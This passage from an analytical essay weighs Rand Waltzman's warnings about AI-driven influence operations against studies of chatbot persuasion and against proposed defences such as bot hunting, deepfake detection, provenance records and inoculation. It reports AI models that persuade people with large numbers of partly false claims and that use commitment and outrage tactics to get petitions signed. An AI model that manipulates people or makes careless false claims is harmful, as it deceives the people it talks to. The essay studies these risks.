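Personalisation made the conversations more persuasive, but only by about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64 points). No method of personalising added more than one point. A month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of the initial change remained.

Smaller studies disagree. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people gave higher ratings to AI-written political messages that matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them, about $2 in every $100 for a sizeable difference in ideology. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. The review in *Personalized to Persuade*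 (2026) calls the findings conflicting and cites experiments by Lin and colleagues as an example of how results can mislead. Personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy in their first three experiments, but the advantage did not hold up in the fourth, the only one with a comparison group without personalisation. The review suggests that personality and moral values may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics.

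These results weaken Waltzman's emphasis on the individual more than they weaken his feedback loop. A profile compiled in advance adds little, but the loop depends on reactions in the moment, and every chatbot in the 2025 experiments could respond to what the person had just said, with or without a profile. That may partly explain why conversations persuaded people more than a fixed message did, although the conversations were also longer and contained more arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a feedback loop to choose replies. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and it learned mainly what works on people in general. At every turn, it picked from at least 12 candidate replies written by a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level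 with one release of GPT-4o.

### Emotion, information and action

The same experiments count against Waltzman's claim that emotional manipulation is at the heart of all influence operations. The model was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. Simply telling it to be persuasive worked better than two techniques that rely on psychological insight: moral reframing, which restates a case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic exchange about personal experience. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 also relied on logic and factual knowledge, while the human debaters told more stories and expressed more support and trust.

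Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many, and they do not hinder a manipulator who does not care about accuracy.

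All this concerns opinions, but Waltzman often worries about what people do. In the 2025 essay he imagines someone using virtual reality to drive a mob to burn down an innocent scientist's house. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested behaviour with 14,779 British adults and real petitions that required a name and email address to sign. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Across models and strategies, the effect on opinions had no clear relation to the effect on signing.

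The second study compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue, one of the best ways to change opinions, increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Arousing empathy and outrage worked better, but helping people plan when and how to act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6) worked better still. A model free to mix all the techniques as it went along achieved a gain of 23.7 points. Appealing to emotion therefore works, as Waltzman says, but several other methods had similar results. The model that mixed techniques comes closest to his idea of adjusting to each person, and it did only slightly better than the best single strategy.

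Another result fits Waltzman's warnings better. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased petition signing mostly among people who already did. In the Indian riots that he described in 2015, the video likewise reached people who were already afraid and angry. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and the experiments do not show that a chatbot could talk people into violence.

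It is also unclear whether such persuasion works better than human persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. A model does have the advantage that it can hold thousands of conversations at once, provided people want to have them. The petition researchers paid their participants to talk, and they suspect that getting people to engage at all is a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. Presence may matter most here, because an absorbing virtual world, or a synthetic persona that somebody has come to like, might hold people's attention long enough for ordinary arguments to work, even if fitting those arguments to each person adds little.

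## The defences he proposes and the evidence for them

Waltzman has been proposing defences since 2015, and most of them are ways to find manipulation early and warn people about it. He has written much less about whether they would work, although his DARPA programme tested one of them.

### Proposals from 2015 to 2025

In September 2015 Waltzman, in *A Center for Cognitive Security*, published a draft plan for an institute where computer scientists would work with psychologists, marketers and political campaigners. In April 2017 he took the plan to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The centre would be nonprofit, nonpartisan and outside government, with six continuing tasks:

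1. develop policies and strategies for cognitive security;
2. set technical goals, and judge which products and research results could meet them;
3. help users put the technology into practice;
4. draw up a research agenda;
5. produce training materials and run workshops and conferences;
6. maintain a response team that identifies influence campaigns and sends out warnings.

He also asked for a body such as the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, to study which laws and policies hamper American operations in the information environment, how to update them, and what kind of organisation should manage cognitive security.

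By 2022 Waltzman was thinking about virtual reality. He wanted researchers to search the psychology literature for ways to manipulate people in virtual worlds, with current or more advanced equipment. Engineers would then build tools to detect these methods. His example was an "emotional canary", an artificial character that would move through virtual worlds and warn of attempts at emotional manipulation.

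The recommendations in his December 2024 essay, in the issue by Triolo and colleagues, protect machines and would not help people whose feeds are full of junk. He called for staged attacks on military AI to expose its weaknesses, confidential channels for reporting those weaknesses, hardware that keeps an audit trail, and enforceable standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

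In May 2025 Waltzman returned to defences that protect people, mainly soldiers. He called for a catalogue of emotional manipulation techniques in virtual reality, software that recognises them automatically, inoculation of "our forces" (teaching soldiers the techniques in advance so that they can resist them later), and new command structures to deliver these measures. The catalogue, still his first step, is essentially the study he had asked for in 2022, when he wrote that nobody had done it.

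### A disease to manage

Waltzman compares the information threat to a chronic disease, which people can manage but not cure, according to the notes to the Information Professionals Association's 2020 podcast. His reasons are clearer in his 2017 testimony. Existing tools could spot Russian trolls and bots, he wrote, because the Russians used fairly crude methods. They may have done so because hardly anyone was resisting. If defenders began to expose the trolls and bots on a large scale, the Russians would improve their methods, and an arms race would follow.

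On this view every defence wears out, so it makes sense to fund a permanent centre rather than a single tool. A doctor treating a chronic disease counts fewer and milder attacks as success. A defender might similarly measure how soon somebody spots a campaign and how far it has spread by then, but Waltzman proposes no such measure. Without one, nobody could tell whether a programme was keeping influence operations under control or achieving nothing. Clint Watts complained at the same hearing that the United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on influence operations since 2001 while al-Qaeda and Islamic State expanded.

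### Hunting bots in 2015

The best test of automated detection with a link to Waltzman is a four-week contest that DARPA held in February and March 2015 for teams from his social media programme. According to *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016), the company Pacific Social had recorded a separate competition in late 2014, in which teams ran bots on Twitter to argue with anti-vaccine activists. DARPA's contestants received a replay of that traffic, with 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets, and had to find the bots that were promoting vaccination without being told how many there were.

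There were 39 bots. Teams earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot early also earned a point for each day left. Five of the six teams found all 39, and the sixth found 38 but made 56 wrong guesses. The winner, the company Sentimetrix, finished on day 16 with one mistake. A team from the University of Southern California made no mistakes but took six days longer.

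Sentimetrix first checked suspicious accounts by hand and found four bots. Analysts then examined accounts that were connected to those four or behaved like them, and found 25 more. These gave them enough examples to train a classifier, which identified the last ten. The three best teams all found that machine learning was not enough by itself. Their clues included stock photographs, sessions that ran for a day without a break, and mismatches such as a bearded older man posting as "MaryJones17".

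These results are impressive, but the contest was easier than detecting bots in real life. The teams knew the topic and which side the bots were on, and a server told them at once whether each guess was right. Because bots were rare, even an accurate detector could mostly flag accounts that weren't bots. One that caught 95% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of other accounts would have found 37 of the 39 bots and flagged about 350 other accounts. The human analysts were there largely to prevent such false positives.

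Generative AI makes many of the 2015 clues useless. The teams looked for sentences like those of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, but language models don't write like that. An image generator can supply a new face for every persona, and Helmus points out that a reverse image search cannot trace such a face to a stolen photograph. Software that looks for AI-written text did little better than guessing on the reworded stolen-election posts. Behavioural clues should last longer, because accounts that exist to boost one another have to connect to one another.

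OpenAI, which exposed the Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026, supplied the model they were using. An outside centre would not see what a supplier sees and would depend on companies to share it. Waltzman knew this would be hard. When a senator asked him in 2017 how to protect private networks, he called cooperation between companies "a really huge problem", since firms that have been attacked don't want their shareholders to know.

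### Detecting deepfakes

Helmus judged in 2022 that forgers were winning the arms race against people trying to detect fake video. In 2018 researchers reported that people in deepfakes blink at an unnatural rate, and within weeks forgers were making deepfakes that blinked properly. In a 2020 Facebook contest with more than 2,000 entrants, detectors reached 82% accuracy on a public set of deepfakes but only 65% on real-world examples that the entrants had not seen before. Those figures are now weak evidence about current detectors and fakes, but any detector faces the same problem with unfamiliar material whenever a new generator appears.

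The blinking episode also suggests a risk in Waltzman's catalogue of techniques, which defenders need but attackers could use as a manual. Helmus cites a warning from the Partnership on AI, a research and policy group, that adversaries will use any public detector to build fakes that escape it. Waltzman does not discuss who should be allowed to read the catalogue.

### What the canary would have to do

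Waltzman mentions the emotional canary in only one sentence, in 2022, but his own scenarios show some of what it would need. A system that tailors its message to each person would have to mistake the canary for a person. The canary would therefore have to be a synthetic persona with a plausible face, a history and simulated body signals for the biometric loop he fears. An attacker who learned to recognise it could escape detection by avoiding manipulation in its presence.

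The canary would also need other canaries to compare notes with. To expose the candidate with the blended face, two canaries with different faces could stand in the same crowd and compare what they saw. This would require a way of matching two recordings, but no theory of emotion. This comparison would not work against the two fake soldiers who spread panic in a military chat room, because they might show everyone the same thing. To catch them, the canary would have to listen to soldiers' private conversations, and many soldiers would object to that.

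The hardest part is deciding what a sensor should report. The therapists Waltzman cites frighten patients to help them, and a patient's racing heart looks like that of someone being manipulated. Good speeches and horror games also stir strong feelings on purpose. Manipulation usually differs from ordinary persuasion in what the speaker conceals, such as their identity, the message's purpose, or the fact that it was tailored to the listener. A sensor that measures emotional pressure does not measure concealment, so it would go off during an honest but rousing speech and might miss a chatbot persuading somebody with a stream of false facts.

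Looking for secret differences between what two people are shown therefore seems more promising than looking for emotion. It would catch only tailored deception, but it could do so without anyone having to judge whose feelings are legitimate.

### Signed pictures and unlabelled advertisements

None of Waltzman's proposals from 2015 to 2025 includes provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it has been altered. Helmus's 2022 primer described provenance as one of five approaches to deepfakes then receiving attention.

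A photographer turns on a secure mode on the phone, which stores the time, place and type of device with the picture. The software computes a short fingerprint from the image and this information and signs it cryptographically. If somebody later changes the image without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches. Viewers can click an icon to see the original picture and any recorded edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media organisations, published technical standards for such records in January 2022.

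As Helmus notes, the system works only if the photographer has turned it on. Many genuine pictures have no record, so a missing record proves little. Even a perfect record can mislead, because a staged scene can be a real photograph. The militiamen's pictures from Iraq were staged in this way, and a signed record would have confirmed the time and place and made the scene look more credible. In the Indian case of 2013, by contrast, a record of the location could have shown that the killings had happened in another country, if angry people had stopped to click on it.

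Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, made a similar point at an event described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and the Battle for Digital Trust*. She called the signed records valuable but said they do not stop people from presenting real material in a false context or sharing whatever suits their identity. The event's host promotes this technology, so it had no obvious reason to publicise its limits.

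The 2026 American election campaign gives some idea of how readily people who use AI video will label it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70% of them carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). A disclaimer is much simpler than a signed record, and these advertisers were mostly operating in the open.

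In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame the patchwork of state laws. According to The Express Tribune (2026), 28 states had legislated on AI in political advertising by May 2026, mostly to require disclosure, and there was almost no federal regulation. Stricter laws might raise the share of American campaigns that label their videos, but they would do little about a covert foreign operation, as Helmus said of the 2019 state deepfake laws. Liars can also leave out the provenance information that helps honest people prove they are honest.

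### Training people to resist

If fakes evade detectors and carry no labels, the remaining defence is the audience's own resistance to them. Waltzman wants soldiers of every rank to receive inoculation "on an ongoing and continuous basis". This fits his comparison of the problem to a chronic disease, and would make sense if the protection fades. He cites no trial showing that inoculation works or how long its effects last.

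Helmus reviews the evidence on media literacy, a broader kind of training that teaches people to question sources and assess their credibility. He finds growing evidence that it protects people against ordinary disinformation. In a 2021 randomised trial by Hwang, Ryu and Jeong, a general media literacy course strengthened people's defences at least as well as one about deepfakes. If that result holds for virtual reality, soldiers may not need a lesson on every item in Waltzman's catalogue. But Helmus gives no figures for how large the protection is or how long it lasts, so this evidence only weakly supports a permanent training programme.

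The virtual reality experiment of November 2026 seems less encouraging about training. Learning about the hidden sensing removed most of the chatbot's lead in persuasiveness ratings but did not clearly weaken its effect on opinions. Knowing about a technique may change how people view the persuader more than it protects them from being persuaded. However, the group was small, and a mid-session disclosure is not a training course. Training may be even less useful against the blended face. None of the people it swayed could see the blend, so a course could only teach them to distrust every candidate's face.

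General distrust is also harmful. Helmus describes experiments by Vaccari and Chadwick in which deepfakes more often left people uncertain than deceived them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Politicians can exploit this distrust by dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Warnings that are too frequent or too vague might also lower trust.

Specific corrections look better. Helmus cites a review of 24 attempts to correct false health claims on social media, which concluded that corrections can reduce the damage. This is the best evidence for Waltzman's response team, though the team would have to move faster than the Army did in Iraq. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, thought it was better to inform the public in advance than to reply, even quickly. He told the senators that Finland worried less about Russian interference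 because its citizens knew Russia's methods and its government had already given them its own account. Inglis took this from a newspaper commentary rather than a study, and Finland differs from the United States in many other ways.

### A defender that also persuades

An institution that protects people's minds has to decide what counts as an attack on them, and its efforts to correct the public's thinking are also attempts to influence it. Waltzman saw part of this danger, writing in his 2015 draft that the techniques could stamp out misinformation or spread it. The draft also lists "semi-automated narrative creation" on the centre's research agenda, as a way to counter an adversary's campaign. A tool that composes persuasive stories for a defender would work as well for anyone else who obtained it, including a later director of the centre.

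As a safeguard, he proposed keeping the centre outside government and away from operations. But he wanted the US government to fund it entirely for the first five years. He admitted that this could make the centre look like an instrument of the US government. The alternative funders he suggested were private foundations and bodies such as the United Nations, which he listed as a non-governmental organisation although governments run it.

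The promise to stay out of operations is weaker still. Waltzman told the senators that the centre "would not be operational", yet his written testimony gives it the response team. A public warning that a story belongs to a foreign campaign is meant to change what people believe about the story, and a mistaken warning discredits real people who agree with it. The legal study he requested alongside the centre also conflicts with the promise, because it was meant to find and update the rules that restrict the government's own information operations. The centre would also never have a reason to close if the problem it addresses cannot be solved.

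DARPA's contest shows how easily defenders can adopt the methods they oppose. The 39 bots belonged to people with a good cause, fighting misinformation about vaccines, but the bots posed as real people and tried to change opinions by deceit. Some first posted anti-vaccine messages to win activists' trust and later switched sides.

The contest also suggests a better safeguard than the one Waltzman chose. Its teams exposed accounts for pretending to be people, even though most doctors would endorse the accounts' message. A centre could likewise limit its warnings to false identities and hidden coordination, and publish its evidence each time. Waltzman's plan puts no limit on what the response team may warn about. Judging content neutrally is much harder. Watts proposed an independent agency that would score news outlets for accuracy, and when a senator pressed him he guessed that RT, the Russian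 state broadcaster, was 70% true, 20% manipulated truth and 10% false. He added that some mainstream outlets would not score very differently. An agency that published such scores would soon be in a political fight.
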